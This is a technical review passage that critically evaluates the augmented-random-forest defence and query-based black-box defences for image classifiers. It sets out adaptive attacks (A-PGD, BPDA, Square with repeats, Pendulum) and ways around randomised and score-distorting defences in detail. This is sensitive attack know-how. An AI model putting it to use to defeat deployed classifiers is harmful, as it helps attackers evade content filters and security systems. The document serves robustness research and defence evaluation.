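The comparison with TRADES is uneven in the same way as Guo and colleagues' comparison with adversarial training. The 71.8% for TRADES under PGD is a white-box result, while ARF's 77.9% was measured against an attacker who doesn't know about the copies or the forest.

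Even for TRADES, 71.8% overstates its robustness, because each PGD attack targeted one random wrong class. The TRADES network that Pérez and colleagues tested kept only 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer.

### Attacks without a budget

The largest gaps between ARF and adversarial training occur under attacks with no limit on distortion. TRADES drops to 7.7% accuracy under DeepFool and 0.6% under C&W L2, while ARF stays at 87.4% and 84.4%. Cohen and Giryes say this is unsurprising, since TRADES trains the network to withstand changes within an L∞ limit and these attacks use other norms.

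The missing distortion budget is at least as important, because the accuracy figures don't show how much each attack had to change the images. Cohen and Giryes's supplement reports this as the average L2 distance between the original images and the adversarial images that fooled each network.

| | Plain network | TRADES | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.58 | 1.48 | 1.46 |
| C&W L2 | 0.80 | 1.99 | 1.67 |
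| Boundary | 0.25 | 1.47 | 0.89 |

DeepFool and C&W had to change the images about two and a half times as much to fool TRADES as to fool the plain network, and Boundary had to change them almost six times as much. TRADES therefore did make the network harder to fool in the L2 norm, even though its accuracy under DeepFool is only 3.7 points higher. For a fairer success rate in such cases, Carlini and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the size of the change after the attack has run and counting any adversarial example beyond it as a failed attack. With a limit of 1.0, for example, TRADES would probably have scored far above the plain network under DeepFool.

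ARF's high scores under these attacks should be a warning, because Carlini and colleagues take the failure of an attack with no limit as a sign that it was applied incorrectly. ARF still scores 87.4% under DeepFool because the attack stops as soon as it has fooled the bare network, without checking whether it has also fooled ARF.

The distances for ARF fit this explanation. The DeepFool images that still fooled ARF had an average change of 0.30, about half the plain network's average of 0.58. If ARF failed when perturbations were large, its average should be the higher of the two. The images that ARF got wrong were probably close to a class boundary before the attack, so a small change was enough to fool the network, and the random copies ended up on both sides of the boundary.

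## What did adaptive attacks do to the augmented random forest?

Adaptive attacks cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the augmented random forest (ARF) on an ordinary network from 77.9% to 5.5%. Cohen and Giryes designed and ran these attacks themselves, and report them in the same paper as the gains. They take this drop as a sign that ARF on an ordinary network works by gradient masking, but say it still performs well on an adversarially trained one. Their attacks were too weak to show how much ARF adds to adversarial training.

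### Attacking the copies without knowing about the forest

A-PGD, their adaptive version of PGD, requires the network's weights and the range of each transformation, but no knowledge of the forest. At every step the attacker makes 256 new copies of the image, computes the network's gradient for each copy, and keeps only the signs. The image then moves by the average of those signs. With $x_i$ for copy number $i$, δ for the perturbation, $f$ for the bare network and $N$ = 256, one step is

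$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta^k + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x_i+\delta^k),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The formula adds the gradient, so $L$ must be something that increases as the network's prediction moves towards that class, such as the negative of the usual loss.

A-PGD resembles EOT, but EOT averages the gradients before taking the sign. Each row in this invented example shows the gradients for one pixel value from four copies.

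| Gradients from the four copies | Step with EOT | Step with A-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5, +0.4, +0.6, +0.2 | +α | +α |
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −0.9 | −α | +0.5α |
| +0.3, −0.2, +0.3, −0.2 | +α | 0 |

A-PGD gives each copy one vote on each pixel value, so a single copy with a huge gradient can't outweigh the other three. But the steps get shorter whenever the copies disagree. Cohen and Giryes ran A-PGD for only ten steps of 0.007 because it is so slow. A pixel value can therefore reach the limit of 0.031 only if about 72% of the copies agree on its direction throughout the attack.

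The printed formula also differs from EOT in that it adds δ to each copy after the transformation, whereas EOT transforms the altered image and carries the gradient back to the original pixels. Suppose one copy is a mirror image, and its gradient indicates a change to the cat's ear on the right. That ear is on the left in the original image, so EOT would make the change there, but the printed formula would make it on the right. If the team's code follows the formula, an attack that carried the gradients back correctly might be even more effective.

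A-FGSM, the single-step version, averages the signs over 256 copies in the same way and moves the image once, by up to ε.

### Imitating the forest

In the white-box test, the attacker also knows the forest and its training data. A forest has no useful gradient, so Cohen and Giryes trained a neural network to imitate it. For CIFAR-10, this network passes the 2,560 logits of the 256 copies through six layers, which output 2,560, 1,280, 640, 320, 160 and 10 values. It has about 11 million weights.

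This kind of training, called distillation, compares the two models' probabilities for all the classes, not just their top choices. The measure is the KL divergence, usually written

$$D = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $q_c$ is the forest's probability for class $c$ and $p_c$ is the imitation's. Suppose the forest gives dog 70%, cat 20% and ship 10%. An imitation that gives 90%, 5% and 5% picks the same label, but its divergence is 0.17 instead of zero. An attacker benefits from the closer match, because it shows which wrong class is the nearest rival. Cohen and Giryes left the correct labels out of this training because they wanted an accurate copy of the forest, including its mistakes.

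The attack then works as follows:

1. Make 256 copies of the current image and run them through the original network.
2. Feed the logits to the imitation and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through the imitation and the network, and change the image by a step of 0.007.
4. After ten steps, give the finished image to the real ARF.

Cohen and Giryes call this BPDA, although the imitation seems to have replaced the forest in the forward pass as well as in the gradient. Replacing the forest in the forward pass matters less than replacing a transformation early in the system would, because no later layer depends on the forest's output.

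They did not run EOT, arguing that it needs a loss differentiable all the way to the forest's output. But the imitation provides such a loss, and Athalye and colleagues had already combined EOT with BPDA.

### The collapse on an ordinary network

The table shows accuracy for ResNet-34, the only network for which Cohen and Giryes report adaptive attacks. Every attack had a budget of ε = 0.031.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
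|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARF, PGD on the bare network | 77.9% | 47.6% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| ARF, A-FGSM | 37.8% | 16.6% | 59.8% | 10.4% |
| ARF, A-PGD | 5.5% | 11.1% | 21.0% | 9.2% |
| ARF, BPDA | 8.8% | 12.8% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| Summed logits, A-PGD | 5.1% | 10.2% | 19.9% | 6.7% |
| Summed logits, BPDA | 8.4% | 12.0% | 32.8% | 11.6% |

On CIFAR-10, a single step of A-FGSM was enough to halve the accuracy that ARF had kept under 100 steps of plain PGD.

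The forest added very little protection. Under A-PGD on CIFAR-10, ARF classified only nine more of the 2,500 images correctly than the summed logits did. The largest difference under A-PGD was 2.4 points, on Tiny ImageNet. This would be expected if the perturbation works in most of the copies. The forest can recover the correct label when some of the logits still point to it, but if the network classifies nearly all 256 copies of a cat as a dog, the logits give the forest little information about the correct label.

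A-PGD did more damage than BPDA on all four datasets, even though A-PGD ignored the forest. Knowing more can't make an attacker weaker, since an attacker who knows everything can still run A-PGD. The higher scores under BPDA must therefore come from weaknesses in that attack, or partly from chance. One likely weakness is the imitation of the forest, which the team trained on the same kind of logits as the forest itself, so it had no examples of a perturbation that works in most of the copies. Its gradients may therefore be poor where the attacker needs them, as they were with BaRT's imitation networks.

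Cohen and Giryes suggest that ARF may count as gradient masking because revealing the forest's gradients greatly reduced its accuracy. But A-PGD reduced it further without using any gradient from the forest. The non-adaptive attacks failed mainly because they optimised the perturbation for one image, while ARF classified 256 others. The protection would therefore have disappeared under adaptive attack even if a fully differentiable classifier had replaced the forest.

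A-PGD also fooled networks it had no access to, apparently because a perturbation that still works after rotations and zooms depends less on the details of one network. On CIFAR-10, the majority vote among nine other networks was 48.6% accurate on plain PGD's images but only 5.8% accurate on A-PGD's. The drop was smaller on the other datasets, from 33.3% to 19.2% on CIFAR-100, from 71.2% to 36.0% on SVHN, and from 46.2% to 38.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

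### ARF on top of adversarial training

Cohen and Giryes have said since 2021 that ARF gives excellent results against adaptive attacks when combined with adversarial training. The scores are high, but most of the robustness comes from the adversarially trained network. Each cell below gives accuracy for TRADES alone, then for TRADES with ARF.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
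| No attack | 86.6% / 84.3% | 53.4% / 49.5% | 92.5% / 92.4% | 44.4% / 39.2% |
| PGD | 71.8% / 76.2% | 46.4% / 46.3% | 70.9% / 80.0% | 38.4% / 35.2% |
| A-PGD | 77.8% / 73.5% | 48.4% / 47.6% | 78.4% / 76.4% | 40.0% / 36.1% |
| BPDA | 84.0% / 82.8% | 50.4% / 46.0% | 75.6% / 72.8% | 37.6% / 35.6% |
| Lowest score over eight attacks | 71.8% / 73.5% | 41.5% / 44.2% | 70.9% / 72.8% | 31.6% / 33.4% |

Under both A-PGD and BPDA, TRADES alone is more accurate than TRADES with ARF on all four datasets. Part of this gap arises because the transformations reduce accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, adding ARF lowers accuracy more on clean images than under A-PGD.

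However, these rows are biased against ARF. A-PGD looks for a perturbation that works across the copies, which TRADES alone doesn't use. An attacker facing TRADES alone would use plain PGD, which lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10 further (to 71.8%, compared with 77.8% under A-PGD). The PGD row is biased in ARF's favour, because the attacker ignores ARF.

A fairer comparison uses the strongest available attack against each system. The last row gives the lowest accuracy over the eight attacks that had an L∞ budget of 0.031: FGSM, PGD, C&W L∞, Square and the four adaptive ones. By this measure, adding ARF raises accuracy by 1.6 to 2.6 points on every dataset.

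That small lead depends on an uneven test. Plain PGD, which gave TRADES its lowest score on CIFAR-10, ran for 100 steps, while A-PGD ran for ten. A longer A-PGD attack could easily erase the difference between 71.8% and 73.5%, which is 41 images out of 2,500. A gain of about two points is still plausible, because Pérez and colleagues' fixed flips and shifts improved accuracy by about as much under AutoAttack.

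The results with VAT are mixed. Each cell gives VAT alone, then VAT with ARF.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20.1% / 82.4% | 15.2% / 59.9% | 43.3% / 81.9% | 31.8% / 42.0% |
| A-PGD | 54.8% / 54.6% | 39.3% / 43.2% | 58.3% / 65.4% | 46.3% / 40.6% |
| BPDA | 58.8% / 63.6% | 43.6% / 42.4% | 62.8% / 66.4% | 43.6% / 36.4% |
| Lowest score over eight attacks | 20.1% / 54.6% | 15.2% / 37.8% | 43.3% / 65.4% | 24.5% / 36.2% |

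When the attacker knows about the copies, VAT with ARF loses much of its lead. Its lowest score is below that of TRADES alone on every dataset except Tiny ImageNet.

ARF still seems to raise VAT's lowest score by a lot, for example from 20.1% to 54.6% on CIFAR-10, but the 54.6% may be far too high. VAT with ARF never faced an attack as well suited to it as plain PGD is to VAT without ARF. Even without ARF, VAT scores 54.8% against A-PGD, although plain PGD shows that most of the images it still classifies correctly have adversarial examples within the budget.

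VAT's own robustness is also unreliable. Cohen and Giryes report in their supplement that, with the larger ResNet-50, PGD reduces the accuracy of VAT alone to 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, while VAT with ARF keeps 78.4% and 52.8%. These cases would be the most interesting to test with an adaptive attack, because nearly all the apparent robustness comes from ARF.

### Signs that the adaptive attacks were weak

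On CIFAR-10, the white-box BPDA attack leaves TRADES with ARF at 82.8% accuracy, 1.5 points below its accuracy on clean images. FGSM, which takes one step and uses no information about the copies or the forest, leaves it at 76.7%. Both attacks have the same budget, so BPDA must have missed some adversarial examples. FGSM also lowers accuracy more than BPDA on CIFAR-100 (44.2% under FGSM, 46.0% under BPDA) and Tiny ImageNet (33.4% and 35.6%). SVHN is the only dataset where BPDA lowers accuracy more than FGSM does. TRADES alone has 84.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA and 75.8% under FGSM.

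Cohen and Giryes say that ARF loses very little accuracy under BPDA when it is combined with adversarial training. The small loss is better evidence that the attack is weak than that the defence is strong.

A-PGD has a similar problem. Although it takes ten steps instead of one, it lowers the accuracy of the combined defences less than A-FGSM does on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with both TRADES and VAT. For VAT with ARF on CIFAR-100, accuracy is 37.8% under A-FGSM and 43.2% under A-PGD.

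One reason may be that the attacks did not use their full budget, which for a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to an L2 distance of 1.72. According to Cohen and Giryes's supplement, the images that fooled ARF on an ordinary network had an average distance of 1.35 for A-PGD and 1.27 for BPDA. Against TRADES with ARF, the averages were 1.61 and 1.38. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because pixels that are already black or white can't get darker or brighter. The rest probably comes from too few steps and from copies that gave conflicting directions.

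The projection as printed may also leave some of the allowed perturbation unused. Cohen and Giryes's general formula scales down the whole perturbation whenever its size exceeds ε, rather than clipping each pixel value separately. If one value has moved by 0.035 and the others by 0.020, the formula reduces the first to 0.031 and the others to about 0.018, even though the others were already within the limit.

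Ten steps with 256 copies each require 2,560 gradients per image. An attacker could use the same number of gradients to take 256 steps with ten copies each, which Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest would work better. An untargeted version of A-PGD would also be a harder test of the defence.

### A black-box attack that hardly worked

A-Square runs the Square attack against the whole system, including the copies and the forest. The attacker sees only the system's outputs. On CIFAR-10, ARF kept 89.2% accuracy, compared with 87.8% when the team ran Square on the bare network. Cohen and Giryes conclude that ARF is robust against this attack.

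The results for TRADES alone make that doubtful. TRADES has no copies or forest to adapt to, so A-Square should be the same as ordinary Square if both run equally long. But TRADES scores 80.9% under Square and 89.6% under A-Square, which is higher than its 86.6% accuracy on clean images. A-Square was probably also limited to ten iterations, which is rarely enough for a random search like Square to find a successful attack.

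An attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate, so the 89.6% probably comes from a different sample of images. All 28 accuracies for A-Square and all 28 for BPDA are multiples of 0.4. With 2,500 test images, accuracy changes in steps of 0.04 points, so only about one result in ten would be a multiple of 0.4, whereas with 250 images every result would be. This strongly suggests that the researchers ran both attacks on 250 images. They say they did this for the slow Boundary attack, but don't say so for these two. The A-PGD results include values such as 5.48% and 77.76%, which would be impossible with 250 images.

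If the BPDA results come from only 250 images, as inferred, they are much less precise than they look. With that sample, an accuracy near 84% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. On CIFAR-10, the 1.2-point lead of TRADES alone over TRADES with ARF under BPDA would be only three images. ARF's 8.8% on an ordinary network would be 22 correct images, one more than for the summed logits.

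Only Cohen and Giryes seem to have published an evaluation of ARF. Their code is public, but until someone runs stronger attacks on the combined defences, the lowest scores in the two tables above are only upper limits on robust accuracy.

### How ARF compares with current adversarial training

TRADES also needs a stronger test than Cohen and Giryes gave it. Pérez and colleagues' TRADES network was 53.1% accurate under AutoAttack, so an attack of that strength would probably reduce the accuracy of TRADES, with or without ARF, to well below the scores in the tables above.

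RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially robust networks, is a better basis for comparison. It measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on its CIFAR-10 list for ε = 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives results from a March 2026 copy of the list, including a 2021 network with 88.7% accuracy on clean images and 66.1% under AutoAttack, and a 2023 network with 93.7% and 63.9%. RobustBench also lists a 2023 network, trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, that reaches 93.3% and 71.1%.

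ARF's main advantage over TRADES was its higher accuracy on clean images, but the best adversarially trained networks are now almost as accurate on them as ARF. One of these networks gets 93.7% of clean images right and 63.9% under AutoAttack, while ARF on an ordinary network gets 5.5% right under a ten-step attack.

These networks, WideResNets with 28 or 70 layers, were trained with newer methods and sometimes far more data than the ResNet-34 in Cohen and Giryes's experiments. An owner who can't retrain a network can't protect it this way, but someone free to choose a network could start with one of these. It is not known whether adding ARF would help, and the TRADES results suggest a gain of a couple of points at most.

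### The visible distortions

Cohen and Giryes respond to the BPDA results partly by showing adversarial images that fooled ARF. They say a person can easily see the distortion, so the images don't meet the usual requirement that the change be imperceptible.

All these images are within the budget of 0.031, the same limit used for PGD and for the attacks on TRADES. Anyone who counts a visible change as a failed attack would therefore have to check the results of those attacks too. Cohen and Giryes do not report a test with human observers. The examples include only images that fooled ARF on all three networks (ordinary, TRADES and VAT). Such images must be unusual on CIFAR-10, where BPDA hardly reduced the accuracy of TRADES with ARF.

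The measured distances don't support the reply either. On CIFAR-10, the BPDA images that fooled ARF on an ordinary network had an average L2 distance of 1.27, compared with 1.38 for TRADES with ARF and 1.36 for VAT with ARF. Yet the images for the ordinary network look the most distorted, which Cohen and Giryes find counterintuitive.

They may still be right about how the images look. To fool ARF, a perturbation has to still work after rotations, zooms and blurring, so it probably has to consist of larger patches, which are easier to see than fine noise with the same L2 distance. That would help if a person checked every image before the system acted on it, but a fully automatic system would still act on the wrong label.

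### Keeping the forest secret

Cohen and Giryes also point out that the owner can quickly train a new forest, even a new one for every classification, and they compare the hidden forest to a secret key.

Keeping the forest secret gives almost no protection against A-PGD, which reduces ARF's accuracy to 5.5% without using the forest. Replacing the forest would therefore not affect the attack. A new forest trained on the same logits would also learn nearly the same rule, so an attack on the old forest would probably transfer to it.

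Training a new forest for every classification would also be slow, since it takes 71 seconds, about 20 times as long as all the other steps for one Tiny ImageNet image. The random settings of ARF's 256 copies are already a secret that the owner renews without extra computation, but A-PGD gets around this by averaging over fresh copies.

### Training the forest on new attacks

Cohen and Giryes also say that the owner can defend against new adaptive attacks by adding images from those attacks to the forest's training data. They did not test this with A-PGD or BPDA.

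The leave-one-out test gives little reason for optimism, since the forest gained almost nothing from having seen an attack type before. A-PGD might be different, because its logits are less like those in the training data. The forest would have to identify an altered image of a cat from its logits, even though the network classifies most of the copies as a dog. It might do this by finding a pattern that images of real dogs don't produce.

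The attacker can respond by training a new imitation and looking for images without that pattern. Attackers can adapt to adversarial training too, but it changes the network so that small perturbations move the logits less. Retraining the forest changes only how the system turns logits into a class, so the attacker can still move the logits as far as before.

### Whether to prefer ARF over adversarial training alone

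Cohen and Giryes still recommend combining ARF with adversarial training. They accept that adversarial training alone did better in the white-box tests designed for ARF, but argue that ARF helps significantly in other settings.

Whether adding ARF improves TRADES's accuracy depends on the dataset, even when the attacker ignores ARF. Under plain PGD, it raises accuracy by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 on SVHN, makes almost no difference on CIFAR-100, and lowers accuracy by 3.2 points on Tiny ImageNet. The improvements are much larger under DeepFool and C&W L2, but those attacks are easy to disrupt.

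For VAT, the improvement under plain PGD is large everywhere. The recommendation therefore makes most sense for an owner who already has a VAT network and expects attackers who have its weights but don't suspect that the system transforms the images. Such attackers would need to learn very little to become dangerous, because A-PGD requires only a rough idea of the transformations, and rotations, shifts, flips and colour changes are among the first anyone would guess.

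## Do these defences stop an attacker who can only send queries?

Random defences slow down an attacker who can only send queries, and many attacks then run out of queries before they succeed. An attacker with enough queries to repeat them regains much of the lost success. Randomness still helps most against query-only attackers, because someone who has the network's weights can average over thousands of random draws in private, while someone who sees only the answers has to send a query for every draw, which may cost money or attract attention.

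### How Square searches

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a search that needs the classifier's scores but no gradients. It tries to shrink the lead of the correct class $y$ over its strongest rival,

$$\ell(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x)$$

where $f_k$ is the score of class $k$. The label is wrong once the lead is negative. With an L∞ budget, the attack works like this:

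1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set every pixel in it to the original value plus or minus ε, with one random sign per colour.
3. Send the new image and compute the lead from the returned scores.
4. Keep the change if the lead is smaller than the smallest so far. Otherwise undo it.
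5. Repeat from step 2 until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, they shrink from 7 by 7 pixels to single pixels. With ε = 0.05, about 1.6 times the usual 8/255, the attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on every image after an average of 115 queries.

### Why noise misleads the search

Most successful squares reduce the lead only slightly, so a little noise in the answers can hide the improvement. Suppose a square reduces the true lead from 2.00 to 1.97, and the defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each answer. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the attacker sees the lead rise instead of fall 34% of the time.

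One reading that is too low can hinder Square on later queries. If noise makes a lead of 2.00 look like 1.85, Square stores 1.85 as the lowest lead so far and rejects later changes that do reduce the lead but give readings above 1.85.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add Gaussian noise of size ν to the pixels of every query. An attacker who tests a step of size μ in direction $u$ then measures

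$$h = \ell(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - \ell(x + \nu v_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are fresh noise. What matters is the ratio α = ν/μ. For attacks that estimate the gradient from such differences, Qin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of queries that grows in proportion to $(\alpha + \sqrt2/2)^2$. Compared with no noise, the bound is about 6 times higher when the noise is as large as the attacker's step, and about 15 times higher when it is twice as large. An upper bound says how many queries are enough, so it doesn't prove that an attacker needs that many.

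The attacker can respond with larger steps. When the noise and step size were both 0.01, an attack called NES almost never failed. But larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

The noise can be very mild. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hinders query attacks, although it is too small to stop white-box attacks. Certified smoothing, by comparison, uses a standard deviation of at least 0.25.

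### Random crops and rotations

Random transformations also change the scores from query to query. *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) compares noise with random crops (keeping at least 80% of the image, then resizing) and random rotations of up to 10 degrees. They added each defence to adversarially trained networks and ran the Square attack for 10,000 steps, with ten queries per step and ε = 0.05. The table gives robust accuracy.

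| | No randomness | Noise | Crop and resize | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.2% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | 9.8% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 25.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8.6% | 14.8% | 16.4% | 15.6% |

The 53.5% and 18.1% for noise include the effect of adversarial training; the noise itself adds 21.3 and 8.3 points. Transformations clearly beat noise only on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the best transformation was ahead by nine images out of 1,000, and on Tiny ImageNet by eight out of 500. Clean accuracy fell slightly, by at most 2.5 points with the transformations and 4.9 with the noise.

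Much of the gain depends on how the system turns random copies into a label. In these tests the attacker saw the scores of single copies, but an image counted as broken only if it fooled a vote over several copies. Ali and colleagues also tested a version that classifies a single random copy, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 50 queries per step. Without the vote, robust accuracy fell from 49.8% to 39.0% with rotation and from 46.1% to 37.4% with noise. With cropping it fell from 48.4% to 26.4%, well below the 36.1% of the same network without any randomness. A vote helps because an attack with 10,000 steps has 10,000 chances to draw a copy that the network misclassifies, and a wrong majority is rarer than a single wrong copy.

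To check whether the randomness itself matters, the team also rotated every image by the same angle. Accuracy was 36.1% at 1 degree, 31.7% at 5 and 26.6% at 10, so a fixed rotation was useless or harmful. But the random version votes over 50 angles and the fixed version uses one. A vote over 50 fixed angles would have separated the effect of randomness from the effect of voting.

Ali and colleagues also say that noise is much more vulnerable than transformations to an attacker who makes 50 queries per step instead of ten. They ran the two attacks on different networks, so their results can't separate the effect of the extra queries from the effect of changing the network.

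### Scaling the scores at random

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query, without changing the image. This changes the probabilities but keeps the classes in the same order, so the label and the accuracy stay the same. For example, if there are two classes and their logits differ by one, the top class gets a probability of 62% when $m$ = 0.5, 73% when $m$ = 1 and 99.995% when $m$ = 10.

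They tried ranges of 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. With the wider range, 99% of the draws are above 10, so the top class nearly always gets a probability close to 100%, and the attacker learns little more than the label. In a test on 1,000 images with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square had a success rate of 59.9% against the narrow range and 43.1% against the wide one, using 10,000 queries per image. In another test on all 10,000 test images, the rates were 69.3% and 53.0%, both higher by more than chance would explain, so small gaps between defences in this paper mean little.

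The defence also makes the reported confidence less reliable. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow range and 4.5% with the wide one. That would be a problem for a user who acts only on confident predictions.

There is also a way around the scaling that needs no repeated queries. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence and sees the scaled logits. Write $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ for the three highest logits. The ratio

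$$\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

doesn't depend on $m$. Logits of 4, 2 and −1 give 0.4, and so do 12, 6 and −3. The ratio shrinks to zero as the top two classes approach a tie, so Square could minimise it instead of the lead and ignore the scaling. Their adaptive tests use averaging instead. Returning rounded probabilities would block this trick whenever $m$ is large, because the top class would show 100% and the others zero.

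### Repeating each query

The general answer to random noise is to send the same image $k$ times and average the scores. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

so $k$ repeats cut the variance by a factor of $k$ and cost $k$ times as many queries. The standard deviation falls only by $\sqrt{k}$, which means that halving the error takes four times the queries. For the square that lowers the lead by 0.03, with both readings averaged over $k$ repeats:

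| Repeats | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of a wrong decision | Queries for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 34% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 9% | 10,000 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 1.7% | 25,000 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.001% | 100,000 |

Dashtbani and colleagues ran this attack against their own defence and three earlier ones, which add noise to the pixels, the logits or the network's internal features. The table shows Square's success rate on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with up to 10,000 queries per image.

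| | No repeats | 10 repeats | 25 repeats | 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on pixels, 0.01 | 89.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Noise on pixels, 0.02 | 79.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Noise on logits | 66.2% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Noise on features | 70.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

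Dashtbani and colleagues summarise the second column as a success rate of almost 80% against noise on pixels and 70% against the other two kinds. They compare this with 57% to 59% for an attack that makes one query per step and stops after 1,000 queries. But the attack with ten repeats had 10,000 queries, and the first column shows that spending them on more steps instead of repeats works about as well. Gao and colleagues found the same for white-box attacks.

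More repeats also weaken random scaling, though it still holds up better than the noise defences. Going from 10 to 25 repeats raised the attack's success rate from 42.5% to 75.7% against the wide range, but only from 55.5% to 62.5% against the narrow one. At 100 repeats the attack succeeded on 72% to 74% of images for every range tested, about ten points less than for the noise defences. These rates probably understate the attack, because 10,000 queries allow only 100 steps at 100 repeats each. Having so few steps would also explain why success against noise on pixels fell from 97% to 84%.

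Qin and colleagues concluded that averaging repeated queries has only a limited effect on their defence. Averaging over 25 repeats removed almost all the protection gained by adding noise to pixels. Ali and colleagues' adversarially trained networks did better. Under 50 repeats, they kept 46.1% and 58.6% accuracy with noise, compared with 36.1% and 48.3% without noise.

### Distorting the scores without randomness

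Averaging repeated queries doesn't help an attacker if the system always gives the same answer to the same image. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence that works this way, changes the scores so that the top class's lead over the runner-up seems to rise and fall in waves while the true lead falls steadily. A search that only accepts a falling lead then gets stuck in a trough.

After a set number of consecutive failed steps, Dashtbani and colleagues' Pendulum attack starts accepting changes that raise the apparent lead. After the same number of further failures, it switches back. Combined with Square, it raised the success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946.

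The Gradient Confusion Defense also gives fixed answers, but its distortion is harder to predict. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's gradients to choose new probabilities for each image. These keep the same top class and stay close to the originals, but make the top class's lead appear to fall in a direction as different as possible from the true one. This adds about 15% to the running time. With 1,000 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the Square attack succeeded on 30.7% of images against this defence, 43.4% against AAA, 47.3% against random scaling and 99.4% without a defence.

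The false direction is still fairly informative. Over ten Square attacks on CIFAR-10, it differed from the true one by an average of 25 to 28 degrees. If two gradients are at an angle θ, the probability that a small step in a random direction helps according to one but not the other is θ/180°, or 16% for 28 degrees. An attacker who follows the false gradient makes cos 28°, or 88%, of the progress per small step that the true gradient would give. On ImageNet many of the angles were near 50 degrees, which raises the probability to 28% and lowers the progress to 64%. An attacker who used many small steps might therefore do much better than Square did in 1,000 queries.

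The adaptive tests of this defence are weak. On ImageNet with a vision transformer (a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the attack success rate was 24.0% with ten repeats per query and 30.1% with Pendulum, but plain Square had already reached 33.8%. Repeating a query to a fixed system wastes queries because it returns the same answer each time. Javeri and colleagues compare the 30.1% with 36.2% for random scaling and 40.5% for AAA. Using 33.8% instead reduces the defence's lead over random scaling to 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 images.

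Random scaling and Gradient Confusion both preserve the label, so neither affects an attack that uses only labels. Hiding or distorting the scores still means the attacker needs more queries, because label-only attacks typically need thousands where score-based ones need dozens.

### Trying the same image again

Randomness also creates a weakness that a fixed system doesn't have. Suppose an altered image fools a random defence 5% of the time. The chance that it fools the system at least once in $N$ independent tries is

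$$1 - 0.95^N$$

If an image has a 5% chance of fooling the classifier each time it is submitted, with new random draws each time, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten tries and 92% in 50. The attacker doesn't need to improve the image, see any scores or know anything about the network. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the system used the same random draws every time, all 50 tries would give the same answer.

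Retrying works if failed attempts have few consequences, the system makes new random choices each time, and one success is enough. Someone uploading a banned picture to a website can often try again after a rejection. Someone trying to fool a camera at a guarded entrance probably can't, and neither can someone whose account closes after three failures.

Classifying many copies of an image and taking a majority vote makes an attacker much less likely to succeed by chance, unless the vote is close. The table shows the attacker's chance of winning the vote when the classifier gets 5% of the copies wrong and when it gets 45% wrong.

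| Copies per vote | 5% fooled, one try | 5% fooled, 50 tries | 45% fooled, one try | 45% fooled, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 92% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 6% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16% | over 99.9% |

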